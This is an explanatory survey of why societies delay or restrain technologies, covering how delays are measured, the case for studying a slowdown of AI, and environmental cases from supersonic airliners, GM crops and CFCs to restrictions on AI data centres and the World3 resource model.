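# Why Societies Delay New Technology: Environmental Harm, Fear of Catastrophe, Rulers' Fear and Complacency

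## What counts as a delay, and the reasons given for it

Most technologies that arrive late, or never arrive, cost too much or do not work. But governments, companies and scientists have also slowed, banned, abandoned or lost technologies that did work, or very probably would have. Economic historians have argued over such cases for decades. More recently, people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence have begun discussing them, because past delays are evidence about whether anyone could slow AI down if that proved necessary.

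A *delay* is the time between when a technology would otherwise have come into existence, or into wide use, and when it did. People choose some delays. *Restraint* is a deliberate decision not to develop or use a technology that seemed feasible and valuable, and a *moratorium* is a declared temporary halt to an activity, by law or by agreement. Other delays come from lost capacity and require no decision, as in *technological regress*, when a society loses techniques it once had.

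The difference matters because a government can lift a ban quickly but may need decades to rebuild a lost skill. A society that chooses to stop using a technology can also lose the ability to use it. The United States last landed astronauts on the Moon in 1972 and then stopped paying for such missions. In June 2026, NASA official Lori Glaze described the agency as trying to "bring back that capability", with a landing planned for 2028, according to MeriTalk's *NASA Targets Artemis III Launch Next Year Ahead of Planned 2028 Moon Landing*.

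The reasons for delay fall into four groups: environmental damage, collapse or the fear of catastrophe, rulers' fear of losing power, and complacency. Concern about environmental damage has led scientists and activists to block experiments in geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to limit warming. A collapsing society loses techniques along with the people who practised them, while fear of catastrophe can stop work before anything has gone wrong, as when the first researchers to recombine DNA organised a moratorium on some of their own experiments. Rulers' fear of losing power is a common explanation for the limits that Japan's Tokugawa shoguns put on firearms. Writers sometimes call this fear paranoia, but the word implies that the fear was unfounded, and a ruler who expects a new machine to help the opposition may be right.

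The fourth family of reasons is complacency or overconfidence. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould stopped bacteria from growing, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, gives this example in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) and blames the delay on minor obstacles rather than opposition. The families can overlap. For example, opponents of nuclear power have cited both the environment and the overconfidence of its engineers.

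### Measuring a delay

The arithmetic is simple:

delay = actual date − counterfactual date

Anyone can look up when a technology arrived, but the *counterfactual date*, when it would have arrived without the cause under study, can only be estimated. Forecasts have the same problem. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* puts a chance of 10% to 50% on legal restrictions that hold back the spread of advanced AI for more than ten years "beyond the counterfactual under laissez-faire". Even after the fact, people could not check that forecast without first agreeing on when the AI would have come without the law.

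Some historians distrust estimates of when a technology would otherwise have appeared. Alex Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, calls it "kind of a silly question" to ask when nuclear weapons would have appeared had Einstein never been born, because history is chaotic and one cannot change a single variable and know the result. This is a good reason to avoid exact dates, but some estimates are still better than others, because we can often find out how many other people were close to the same invention.

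Alexander Graham Bell filed for a patent on the telephone on February 14, 1876, a few hours ahead of Elisha Gray. Without Bell, the telephone would probably have arrived at about the same time. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions that several people made independently. The list shows that duplication happens, but not how often.

Independent discovery seems to be rare in ordinary research. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Matt Clancy estimates a 2% to 3% chance that someone else independently makes the discovery in a typical scientific paper at about the same time. One of the better sources of evidence is structural biology, where teams deposit their protein models in a shared database before publication. More than one team had been working on 2.9% of the proteins.

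Suppose the first team gives up, and that in every later year there is the same chance *p* that somebody else completes the work. The chance that nobody has done so after *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which comes to between 54% and 67% after twenty years if *p* is 2% to 3%. Important problems attract more people, so Clancy tries 10% a year for those, which lowers the twenty-year figure to 12%. An idea with a 10% yearly chance has even odds of being found within about seven years, while one with a 2.5% chance needs about 27. This assumes that *p* stays constant, and Clancy points out that it could rise as related knowledge grows, or fall as researchers move on to other things.

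Many famous inventions, like the telephone, had more than one inventor working on them. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter examined about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970. He found more than one effort for 105 of them, and more than one success or near-success for 72, or nearly 40%. The first count is generous because it includes people who only described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. Potter also could not always tell whether two inventors had worked independently.

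Joel Mokyr (2001), in *King Kong and Cold Fusion*, objects that people who rely on such counts are asking the wrong question. Edison and his rivals all drew on the same Western knowledge of electricity. Someone else would have made the light bulb without Edison, but Mokyr argues that other cultures would probably never have made it without that knowledge. So a counterfactual date for an invention depends on what we remove from history. By the same reasoning, a law against selling a product should usually cause a shorter delay than a halt to the science behind it, because the law leaves the science intact.

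By contrast, the atomic bomb depended on a single programme in 1945. Wartime Germany was the feared rival, but Popp and Reed conclude that it lacked the technical and economic means to build a uranium bomb. It might have built a few plutonium bombs, but only if it had begun a coordinated, aggressive project by about mid-1940. German scientists never reached the basic understanding of how a bomb works that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Britain, set out in a memorandum that year. Toby Ord (2022) describes the scientific, engineering and political prerequisites for developing the bomb and gives many examples of countries that failed to meet them. If the United States had not funded the Manhattan Project, the bomb would have come later, but no rival was close behind, as Elisha Gray was with the telephone, to show how much later.

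### The argument for studying slower AI

Much of the current interest in these cases comes from Grace's essay of December 2022. She argued that people who feared AI might kill everyone had mostly dismissed slowing it down without examining the idea. She had no strong view on whether any particular measure was wise, but she objected that the same people took on the enormous difficulties of making AI safe with enthusiasm, while treating the difficulty of slowing it as a reason to stop thinking. By slowing she meant anything from lower funding for the field, or a shift of effort towards less risky work, to a halt on some kinds of research until there was strong confidence in their safety.

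She argued that people often pass over valuable technologies for reasons of safety or ethics. Her examples range from human cloning to vaccines against strep A. US regulators barred human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. The list reflected her guesses about which technologies would be valuable. She also addressed the usual objection that if one country slows down, another will win.

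Grace answered with a simple game in which two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone also takes ten units from the other. With no danger of disaster, building is always the better move. Now suppose that if either or both players build, there is a probability *d* that everything is destroyed and both lose ten units. If the other player holds back, building yields an expected −1 − 10*d* + 10(1 − *d*), or 9 − 20*d*, and holding back yields zero, so building is better only while *d* is below 45%. If the other player builds, holding back loses ten units whether or not disaster strikes, and building loses an expected 1 + 10*d*, so building is better until *d* reaches 90%. Between 45% and 90%, each player's best move is to copy the other. Grace worked through the case where *d* is 50%.

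The payoffs are made up, as she says, but other numbers give the same general result, that whether there is a race at all depends on how dangerous the technology is. There is also a weak point, which is that the two sides may disagree about *d*. A player who believes it is 10% will build regardless, and a player who believes it is 50% should build too if they expect the other to.

The argument has since grown into a small research literature. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models restraint now as a way to keep the option of halting later, although it judges the 2023 open letter for a pause on giant AI experiments premature in hindsight. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI even if everyone agrees by then that they should. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers the race and finds that a pact between two powers holds only while each still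 has time to respond to a secret advance by the other.

### Collecting the cases

A few months before Grace's essay, Matthijs Maas, who worked on AI governance at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had listed about 160 candidate cases of delay, many of which, he wrote, still needed much more analysis. Maas's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on the legal forum Verfassungsblog, groups a sample of them by the apparent reason. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. Bureaucratic infighting held up India's nuclear weapons. A Soviet committee dropped a planned national computer network. In England, investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Weavers had worked for some five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it sooner.

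That last case is a delay but hardly restraint, which Maas himself defines as a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely. The list helps in finding cases, but it is so broad that it is a poor basis for counting them.

Maas thinks there may be more than 160 cases of restraint. People remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop, but a machine that nobody built gets a footnote at most. Later observers also tend to assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, and that governments would have raced to build it if it could.

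The opposite error is to count a project as delayed when it was merely a bad investment. Maas's essay lists the electric car, a serious contender in the United States around 1900, and attributes its decline to a local cultural preference for petrol cars, which drivers came to see as more masculine and better suited to touring. One reader found this deeply implausible and argued instead that batteries could not compete with the combustion engine until very recently. Another replied that the two explanations are hard to separate, since electric cars seemed feminine partly because they made shorter trips and needed no hand crank.

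Better evidence points to a third explanation. *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption of electric and gasoline cars* (Taalbi and Nielsen, 2021) used data on more than 36,000 American car models to explain which technology manufacturers chose. It found that the slow spread of electricity grids had a key effect, and estimated that if the grids had arrived 15 or 20 years earlier, they would have tipped the balance towards electric cars, especially in cities. Taalbi and Nielsen's Scientific American article, *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*, adds that electric cars of the 1910s averaged about 90 miles on a charge and were not expensive for their performance. This counts against both the battery and the cultural explanations. Either way, nobody refused the electric car out of caution, so it is not a case of restraint.

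AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a much narrower definition. It looks for cases in which an actor could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not fall directly on that actor, such as risks to strangers. This rules out the flying shuttle and the electric car. It also rules out most delays by rulers who fear losing power, since those rulers are protecting themselves.

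As of October 2023, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed only three investigated cases: geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them. Such trials might have made Covid-19 vaccines available more than a month earlier, but the first one for a Covid vaccine took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. AI Impacts estimates that this caution cost $1 trillion to $10 trillion and led to between 100,000 and a million deaths, though these figures are very rough.

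AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* offers several general lessons. Social norms can outweigh very large rewards when enforceable rules back them. For example, a drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of its regulator might not have survived. Scientists have unusual influence while a field is young. Regulators are blamed for approving something harmful and get little credit for approving something good, so they lean towards refusal. Limits on use also slow development, because manufacturers lower their costs as they produce more. Opponents cite memorable accidents for decades, though AI Impacts cannot tell how far the accidents caused the opposition and how far they only gave it examples.

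AI Impacts' main doubt about its own cases is whether those who could have developed the technology stood to gain from it. Earlier vaccines would have saved many lives, but it is unclear whether Pfizer or Moderna would have earned more from them, so the companies may not have been very tempted to provide them sooner. AI Impacts expects developers to capture the value of AI more easily than anyone could capture that of nuclear power or geoengineering. Maas is also cautious about comparing past cases with AI. Restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and offered no profit along the way, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the technology. He judges these conditions weaker or absent for AI.

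A claimed case of restraint therefore has to pass three tests. The technology must have been feasible at the time, it must have been valuable to whoever refused it and not just to society at large, and the refusal must have depended on the stated reason. The electric car fails the third test. Challenge trials pass the first and third, but their value to the companies is doubtful. The stated reason does not have to be true. England's would-be sawmill builders were wrong about the law, and if Maas has the history right, their mistake stopped them as effectively as a real ban would have.

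## Restrictions meant to protect the environment

Some technologies harm people who gain little from them. An airport's neighbours hear the aircraft whether or not they fly, and a town can lose water to a plant whose customers live elsewhere. Environmental restrictions usually begin when some of these people organise. They then look for an approval the project needs, such as a building permit, a budget vote, a licence to sell or a connection to the electricity grid. Small groups can win this way because they may need to persuade only one council or a few undecided senators, rather than a whole country.

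A developer who fails to get permission can wait, change the design, move or give up. These choices delay the technology by very different amounts, though opponents may count any of them as a victory. Moving may delay it by a few months, while giving up can delay it by decades unless someone else takes over.

### Supersonic airliners

In June 1963 President Kennedy committed the United States to building a supersonic transport (SST), an airliner that would fly faster than sound. No manufacturer could afford the risk, so the government paid most of the cost, and the project depended on Congress to keep funding it.

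An aircraft flying faster than sound trails a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent eight booms a day over Oklahoma City for six months to test how residents would react. Residents made more than 12,000 calls, mostly complaints, and filed over 5,000 damage claims, according to Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* The FAA pointed to a survey in which 73% said they could live with the booms indefinitely, down from 91% at the start. The share who were more than a little annoyed had risen from 37% to 56%, so people were not getting used to the noise. Anger over the damage claims turned Oklahoma senator Mike Monroney, until then a champion of aviation, against the supersonic transport (SST).

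*The Great Boomdoggle*, a paper on the campaign, traces the early opposition largely to the Swedish scientist Bo Lundberg. In March 1967 William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom with a handful of friends and colleagues. It had about 230 members by June. A wider coalition took over in 1970 for the fight in Congress. On March 18, 1971, the House voted 215 to 204 to end the funding, and six days later the Senate refused to restore it. In 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over the United States.

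The rival explanation is that the SST was a bad investment. American Heritage's *Why America Has No Concorde Jet* argues that Congress saved the country from a commercial disaster. Boeing had won the contract with a movable-wing design, which it abandoned after 22 months because the aircraft would have been too heavy to carry a profitable load. Britain and France finished a supersonic airliner, Concorde, but Pan Am and TWA dropped their options to buy it in 1973, and only the two countries' state-owned airlines took any. Concorde had about 100 seats but burned more fuel than a Boeing 747, which had up to 452. According to HistoryNet, the Senate debate in May 1971, before a final vote of 58 to 39 against the SST, was mostly about whether the aircraft made economic sense. *Advice and Dissent*, a study of scientists as government advisers, says the public objected to the SST both as a waste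 of taxpayers' money and as a serious nuisance.

The two explanations are hard to separate, because a ban on overland flight removes many of the routes that might have paid for the aircraft. The House margin was so narrow that six changed votes would have preserved the funding, so the campaign against the boom may well have decided the vote. But Americans probably would not have been flying in SSTs by 1980 even without the campaign, since the airlines did not want them.

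The 1973 ban is more likely to have caused a long delay. Researchers did not yet know how much sonic boom people would tolerate, so the FAA prohibited all civil flight above Mach 1, the speed of sound, however quiet the aircraft. It allowed exceptions only for research and testing. Even a manufacturer that solved the noise problem could not have sold an aircraft for supersonic flights over land.

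President Trump's order of June 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight* (2025), gave the FAA 180 days to repeal the ban. The agency missed that deadline and published a proposal in July 2026. Under the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), an airliner could fly at any speed if its boom raised the pressure at the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom measured about 2 pounds per square foot, according to Popular Science, or roughly 18 times the proposed limit. National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) describes one way to meet the limit, called "Mach cutoff", in which the aircraft flies high and only slightly faster than sound, so that the atmosphere bends the boom upwards before it reaches the ground. Trump's order calls for final noise standards by June 2027.

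Popular Science objects that the FAA made its proposal before anyone had tested how communities respond to the new aircraft, and that the fuel and cost problems remain. If the magazine is right about cost, the ban may have delayed supersonic travel by much less than the 53 years it has been in force.

### Genetically modified crops

Opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe used the licensing system to delay them. European Union governments stopped approving new GM crops from 1998 until 2004, citing unknown risks to health and the environment. The only GM crop that EU farmers grow commercially is still an insect-resistant maize approved before the halt. Since 2015, each country has been free to ban cultivation on its territory, and more than half have done so.

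European farmers feed their animals large amounts of imported GM soya, so fear of the food cannot be the whole explanation. Consumers had also lost trust in food regulators during the mad cow crisis of the 1990s. Some businesses stood to lose from the new seeds, including makers of the pesticides that the seeds would replace. Farmers in the Americas still planted GM crops widely, but the European restriction moved some of the research abroad. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF transferred the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina and stopped developing GM crops for the European market.

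The EU is loosening its rules for gene editing, which changes a plant's own DNA and often adds no gene from another species. Its highest court ruled in 2018 that edited plants fell under the strict GM rules. In June 2026 lawmakers approved separate rules, set out in the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026). Osborne Clarke (2026), a law firm, describes this as a move to regulating plants by their final genetic make-up instead of how they were bred. The rules came into force in July 2026 but will apply only from 2028. Countries may still ban cultivation of the more heavily altered plants, according to ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*. Inf'OGM (2026), a French publication critical of GM crops, says the law will in practice deregulate the vast majority of new GM crops.

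#### The cost of delaying Golden Rice

The best-known attempt to estimate the losses from opposition to GM crops concerns Golden Rice. Scientists gave this rice two extra genes so that the grain makes beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds children and makes common infections more likely to kill them. The developers had a prototype in 1999 and hoped for commercial varieties by 2002.

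Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated that India lost about 1.4 million years of life over a decade because of the delay in introducing Golden Rice. In their model, a government fears that approval will bring some cost, political or otherwise, beyond the known cost of the programme. It expects to learn whether the fear was justified, but does not know when. The model therefore gives the date, κ, an exponential distribution, *f*(κ) = *h*e^(−*h*κ), where *h* is the chance per year that the answer arrives. The average wait is 1/*h* years. The government approves the rice at once only if doing so looks better than waiting for the answer.

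India had waited even though the known benefits of approval were far above the known costs. Wesseler and Zilberman inferred that its government must have been acting as if approval carried an extra cost of at least $199 million a year. They also concluded that opponents benefit from producing new arguments just when a technology is close to approval.

The calculation's weak point is that it assumes the cause of the delay. It treats the rice as available from early 2000 and counts whatever made the government hesitate as a perceived cost. But the varieties have ranged from 1.6 to 35 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, and the early ones were at the low end. In WashU's *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises*, the anthropologist Glenn Stone offers a different explanation. He said the rice had failed in the test plots of the Philippine institutes leading the work,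 and nobody had yet submitted it to the country's regulator for approval. Activists had destroyed one test plot, in 2013. In *Golden Rice no progress to be seen do we still need it* (2016), Wesseler and Zilberman answered their critics and stood by their conclusion that misguided regulation had led to the loss of millions of healthy life years. The two accounts are partly compatible, because heavy regulation also makes breeding a variety that farmers want slower and more expensive.

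A newer estimate covers more countries and gives a higher death toll. Abi Olvera calculates that the delay has killed about 106,000 children, or about 5,300 a year over twenty years, and blinded another 210,000 to 425,000, according to Reason's *Over 100,000 Kids Have Died Due to Greenpeace Blocking Genetically Enhanced Rice* (2026). Critics think the death toll is several times too high, because deaths from vitamin A deficiency have fallen steeply since the 1990s. The Global Burden of Disease study estimated around 17,000 such deaths worldwide in 2021, and Golden Rice would have reached only some of those children.

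In the clearest case of delay, a finished product lost its approval on environmental grounds. The Philippines issued a permit for commercial growing of a genetically modified (GM) rice in July 2021. Opponents petitioned for a writ of kalikasan, a court remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. The Court of Appeals revoked the permit in April 2024, according to PhilRice (2024), the state rice institute. PhilRice appealed, and the Supreme Court was still reviewing the case in December 2025, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). Yet by June 2026 the country had approved another GM rice, enriched with iron and zinc, over the protests of the farmers' network MASIPAG, as Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* reports.

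### Research on reflecting sunlight

Opponents of solar geoengineering have intervened much earlier, at the stage of experiments. Solar geoengineering would spread fine particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect a little sunlight and cool the planet, as large volcanic eruptions do. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, puts the possible benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and the cost at a thousandth of that. These estimates are very rough and leave out harms that nobody has yet been able to measure.

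Scientists proposed the method in 1974, but for three decades most climate researchers treated it as taboo. Many feared that a cheap way to lower temperatures would weaken the case for cutting emissions. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, an influential atmospheric chemist, published a paper that took the method seriously. Korzekwa reports that the number of papers on the topic grew more than twentyfold within two years.

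Outdoor experiments have fared worse. A Harvard group planned to fly a balloon over northern Sweden in June 2021, at first only to test its equipment. Later flights would have released at most a few kilograms of mineral dust. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, and environmental groups objected. The Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, then called off the flight, and Harvard ended the project in 2024. The opponents did not need a law, because the experiment depended on a launch company and an advisory committee that did not want the controversy.

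Korzekwa argues that the case against geoengineering experiments is partly circular. One reason people give for blocking them is that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but that evidence is missing partly because they have blocked even small experiments. He sees the absence of actual geoengineering as weaker evidence that opposition has delayed the technology. Governments might have held off anyway, since the particles would act within months or years and the harm from warming is not yet very great. So far, opponents have mainly delayed finding out whether it would work.

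That could still matter a great deal if a government decided to go ahead in an emergency. Tennessee banned the release of such particles in 2024 and Florida did the same in 2025, while Britain's research agency ARIA began funding a programme that includes small outdoor tests.

### Chlorofluorocarbons

The restriction on chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, had nearly the opposite effect. Manufacturers used these cheap, stable gases in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs rise into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight splits them and frees chlorine that destroys ozone. Ozone shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978.

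Chemical companies started looking for substitutes for CFCs, but DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its search around 1980, when further restrictions seemed unlikely. The substitutes it was considering would cost more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them while CFCs remained legal.

In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. DuPont resumed its research the following year, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1988 DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs. As substitutes appeared, governments tightened the treaty, and rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996. Carmakers switched their air conditioners to a new refrigerant. Some electronics firms that had cleaned circuit boards with CFCs found they didn't need to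 clean them.

The usual rival explanation is self-interest. DuPont was well placed to sell patented substitutes, and a treaty that bound its competitors would create the market for those substitutes. That may explain why the company came to support the treaty, but it is not evidence against the treaty's effect on innovation, because there was little profit in a more expensive product without a restriction.

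AI Impacts lists CFCs among the plausible cases of restraint that it has not investigated, but people gave up only a family of chemicals and continued to use refrigerators. Every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, and according to a 2022 scientific assessment sponsored by the United Nations, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. Many of the first substitutes were strong greenhouse gases, which governments agreed in 2016 to phase down as well.

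### AI data centres

Environmental restrictions on AI fall mainly on data centres, the buildings full of computers that companies use to train and run their models. A data centre needs a site, a large supply of electricity and often water for cooling, and each of these can require separate permission.

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, when the industry was using about 7% of the country's electricity, citing pressure on power, land and climate targets. It ended the pause in 2022 but continued to control total capacity. In 2023 it allotted about 80 megawatts to four operators, chosen partly for energy efficiency. A megawatt can supply roughly several hundred to a thousand homes, and the largest AI campuses need hundreds or thousands of megawatts.

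Ireland restricted new data centres mainly to avoid blackouts. Data centres used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024. From 2021 the regulator told grid operators to consider a data centre's location and whether it could supply its own power, and new data centres effectively could not connect to the grid in Dublin. A December 2025 policy allows new connections again, but requires new data centres to provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match their demand. After a transition period, they must also cover 80% of their yearly use with additional renewable power.

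#### The American restrictions

American restrictions on data centres are mostly local. In Texas, though, Governor Greg Abbott paused all new data-centre connections to the grid during an energy audit, according to *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, an article by Slade, Stockton and colleagues from the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November 2026, promised a statewide moratorium on approvals and construction. Oregon has paused certain permits for new and expanded centres.

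On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided on local measures about data centres. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 and says that voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them. Other trackers count up to 47. Most of the successful measures neither banned construction nor halted all planned facilities, as shown by the details in National Law Review, in Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* and in The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). Some reports nevertheless gave the impression that all these places had banned data centres. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), for instance, says that every successful measure either banned construction or halted all planned facilities.

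| Where | What the measure forbids or requires | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Many communities, especially in the Midwest | No data centre above a set electrical demand, typically 25 megawatts | National Law Review |
| Urbana and Hubbard, Ohio | No data centres at all | Engadget |
| A community in Kansas | No centre using over 100,000 gallons of water a day, for ten years unless voters reverse it | The New Republic |
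| Communities in some states | A short halt, such as 180 days, while officials write new rules | National Law Review |
| Various communities | Officials need the public's approval before a project can go ahead | Engadget |
| Harwood, North Dakota (rejected) | Public hearings before approval of large industrial projects | Engadget |

A 25-megawatt cap allows an ordinary data centre but rules out the giant campuses that AI companies want. In practice this nearly bans frontier AI facilities, though many of these communities may never have attracted one. State law often protects projects that already have approval. The electorates were also small. Slade and colleagues count 265,967 votes in all, an average of fewer than 6,000 per measure, with 77% in favour of restrictions. More votes were due in December in Arkansas and North Dakota.

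#### Complaints and replies

The most common complaint is about electricity bills. A utility that builds power plants and lines for a data centre may spread the cost over all its customers, and heavy new demand can push up the price of power. Peter Hubbard, who in November 2025 won a seat on the commission that regulates Georgia's electric utility, says in Wired's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) that voters' main concern was the cost of living. Data centres were a close second, he says, because they used water, electricity and land and paid little tax.

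Air pollution matters most where a company makes its own power. In Memphis, Black-led groups fought Elon Musk's company xAI over pollution from its site and the lack of public oversight. Capital B traces much of the national movement against data centres to that dispute and argues that communities of colour are more likely to have data centres nearby. People in other communities, and in more than one party, also oppose them. Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites an Ohio Northern University poll in which 55% of Ohio adults opposed data centres in their communities, with little difference between cities, suburbs and farming areas.

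The industry replies that data centres bring investment, construction jobs and tax revenue, that newer cooling systems use far less water, and that companies can pay for their own power. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to keep its data centres from raising other customers' bills, and to replenish more water than it uses. President Trump said that communities refusing data centres would end up "backwards and poor". Whether residents pay more depends largely on the rates that state regulators set, so a company's promise on bills protects them most where regulators write it into those rates.

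#### Cancelled or moved?

The best-known figures on blocked and delayed data centers come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs. According to Wired, it found that local opposition blocked six projects and delayed ten between May 2024 and March 2025, together worth $64 billion. In the following three months, opposition blocked eight and delayed nine, together worth $98 billion. The researchers relied on public documents, and Miquel Vila, who wrote the study, acknowledges that construction was also growing fast, so the increase in disputes may reflect the increase in projects. The dollar totals combine cancellations with postponements and do not show whether a developer who lost in one county built the same project in another.

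Individual cases suggest that many restricted projects still go ahead, either elsewhere or in a changed form. During Singapore's pause on new data centres, developers turned to the Malaysian state of Johor, just across the strait. Within a few years, Johor grew from almost nothing into one of the largest data-centre markets in Southeast Asia. In Tucson, Arizona, the city council refused in August 2025 to annex the site of a huge project whose developer wanted city water. The developer kept the site and switched to a cooling system that needs much less water.

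Restrictions may also be making capacity scarcer overall. National Law Review cites early market commentary that data centres that already have approvals and power are gaining value, as one would expect if replacements were harder to build. This is thin evidence so soon after the vote. It also doesn't show how much the restrictions slow AI itself, which depends on how far computing power limits progress.

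### Delay or redirection

The effect of an environmental rule on new technology depends largely on whether it forbids the harm or the whole activity. The Montreal Protocol restricted particular chemicals, so companies could keep selling refrigerators if they found another way to cool them. The 1973 rule on supersonic flight restricted speed, so manufacturers had no incentive to make the sonic boom quieter. The noise limit that the FAA proposed half a century later would give them one.

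Even a well-aimed rule works only if engineers can develop a substitute and companies believe the rule is coming. DuPont slowed its search for alternatives when the threat of regulation faded and sped it up when the threat returned. Engineers must also be free to experiment, and geoengineering differs from refrigeration in this respect. If opponents stop small tests of geoengineering, nobody can find out whether a safer version exists.

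How long a restriction delays a technology also depends on how much territory it covers. CFC makers eventually had no unregulated country to move to. Seed companies and data-centre developers have had plenty of other places to go, so a local refusal can move their projects elsewhere while barely delaying the technology. The delay grows as more places refuse, and it could grow quickly if the remaining sites lack electricity.

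American data-centre measures differ widely on these points. A developer in Kansas can keep water use below 100,000 gallons a day by cooling with air, though this uses more electricity. Ireland's requirement for new electricity generation is expensive, but a company can meet it. A 25-megawatt cap rules out a 1,000-megawatt campus, so a developer who wants one has to build in another town.

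## Scarcity, collapse and the loss of technical knowledge

Some technologies arrive late even though nobody opposed them. The people who might have paid for them need the money for fuel or food instead, or the workers who know a technique die before training anyone. The evidence on such delays is thin and comes mostly from ancient societies. The best-known attempt to apply the idea to the modern world is a computer model from 1972.

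### Scarce resources and rising prices

A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built the World3 model for the Club of Rome, an association of business leaders, scientists and officials worried about long-term problems. World3 links population, capital, farming, pollution and non-renewable resources. The group's book, *The Limits to Growth*, presented twelve scenarios for 1900 to 2100 as illustrations, not predictions. In the "standard run", which assumes no great change in behaviour, growth stops early in the twenty-first century. Output and food supplies then fall steeply, followed by population.

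Depletion causes that fall. Mining companies take the richest and shallowest deposits first, so each later tonne needs more machinery. Let *f* be the share of industrial capital that has to work at obtaining resources. Slightly simplified, World3 then calculates

industrial output = industrial capital × (1 − *f*) ÷ 3

because it assumes $3 of capital for each dollar of yearly output. While at least 60% of the original resources remain, *f* is 5%. It rises to 20% when 40% remain and to 50% when 30% remain, at which point the same factories turn out only about half as many goods as before. Machines also wear out. Once output no longer covers replacements, the stock of capital shrinks and output falls further. World3 has no separate sector for research, but a society in that position would have little left over for new technology.

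Several researchers have since checked the scenarios against what happened. Graham Turner found in 2008, and again in 2012, that the standard run fitted best. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, used a later version of World3 and found that two other scenarios fitted best. One assumes twice the resources and collapses from pollution instead. The other assumes very wide use of new technology and delays the decline until late in the century. Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, used a computer to fit the model's parameters as closely as possible to eight data sets, most covering 50 years. Their version still collapsed, between 2024 and 2030, because resources ran out.

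The fit is less impressive than it sounds. The recalibration cut the overall error by 18%, but it made the match worse for food, resources and human welfare. One of the fitted values puts labour force participation at 102%, which is impossible. The researchers used fossil fuel consumption to represent resources, but this measures how fast people burn the fuels, not how much is left. Nebel and colleagues acknowledge that their data are worst for resources and pollution, the two possible causes of the collapse. The scenarios are also similar until they peak, so a good match with the years of growth is weak evidence about what comes afterwards.

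Americans spent about 13% of national income on energy around 1980 and about 6% in the late 2010s. That share should have risen if extraction were absorbing a growing part of the economy.

Economists' main objection to World3 is that it gives prices too small a role. When a material grows scarce, its price rises, which gives people a reason to find more of it, use less of it or invent a substitute. In 1932 John Hicks proposed that a change in relative prices encourages inventions that save on whatever has become expensive, an idea economists call *induced innovation*. David Popp's *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002) tested this on American patents from 1970 to 1994 and found that patenting of energy technologies rose soon after energy prices did, with most of the effect coming within about five years. High oil prices in the late 2000s and early 2010s likewise helped to pay for better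 ways of fracturing shale, and American crude production more than doubled between 2008 and 2019.

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet on the argument in a wager with the biologist Paul Ehrlich over the prices of five metals. By 1990 all five prices, adjusted for inflation, had fallen, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. Simon was partly lucky with the dates, because metal prices rose over many other ten-year periods.

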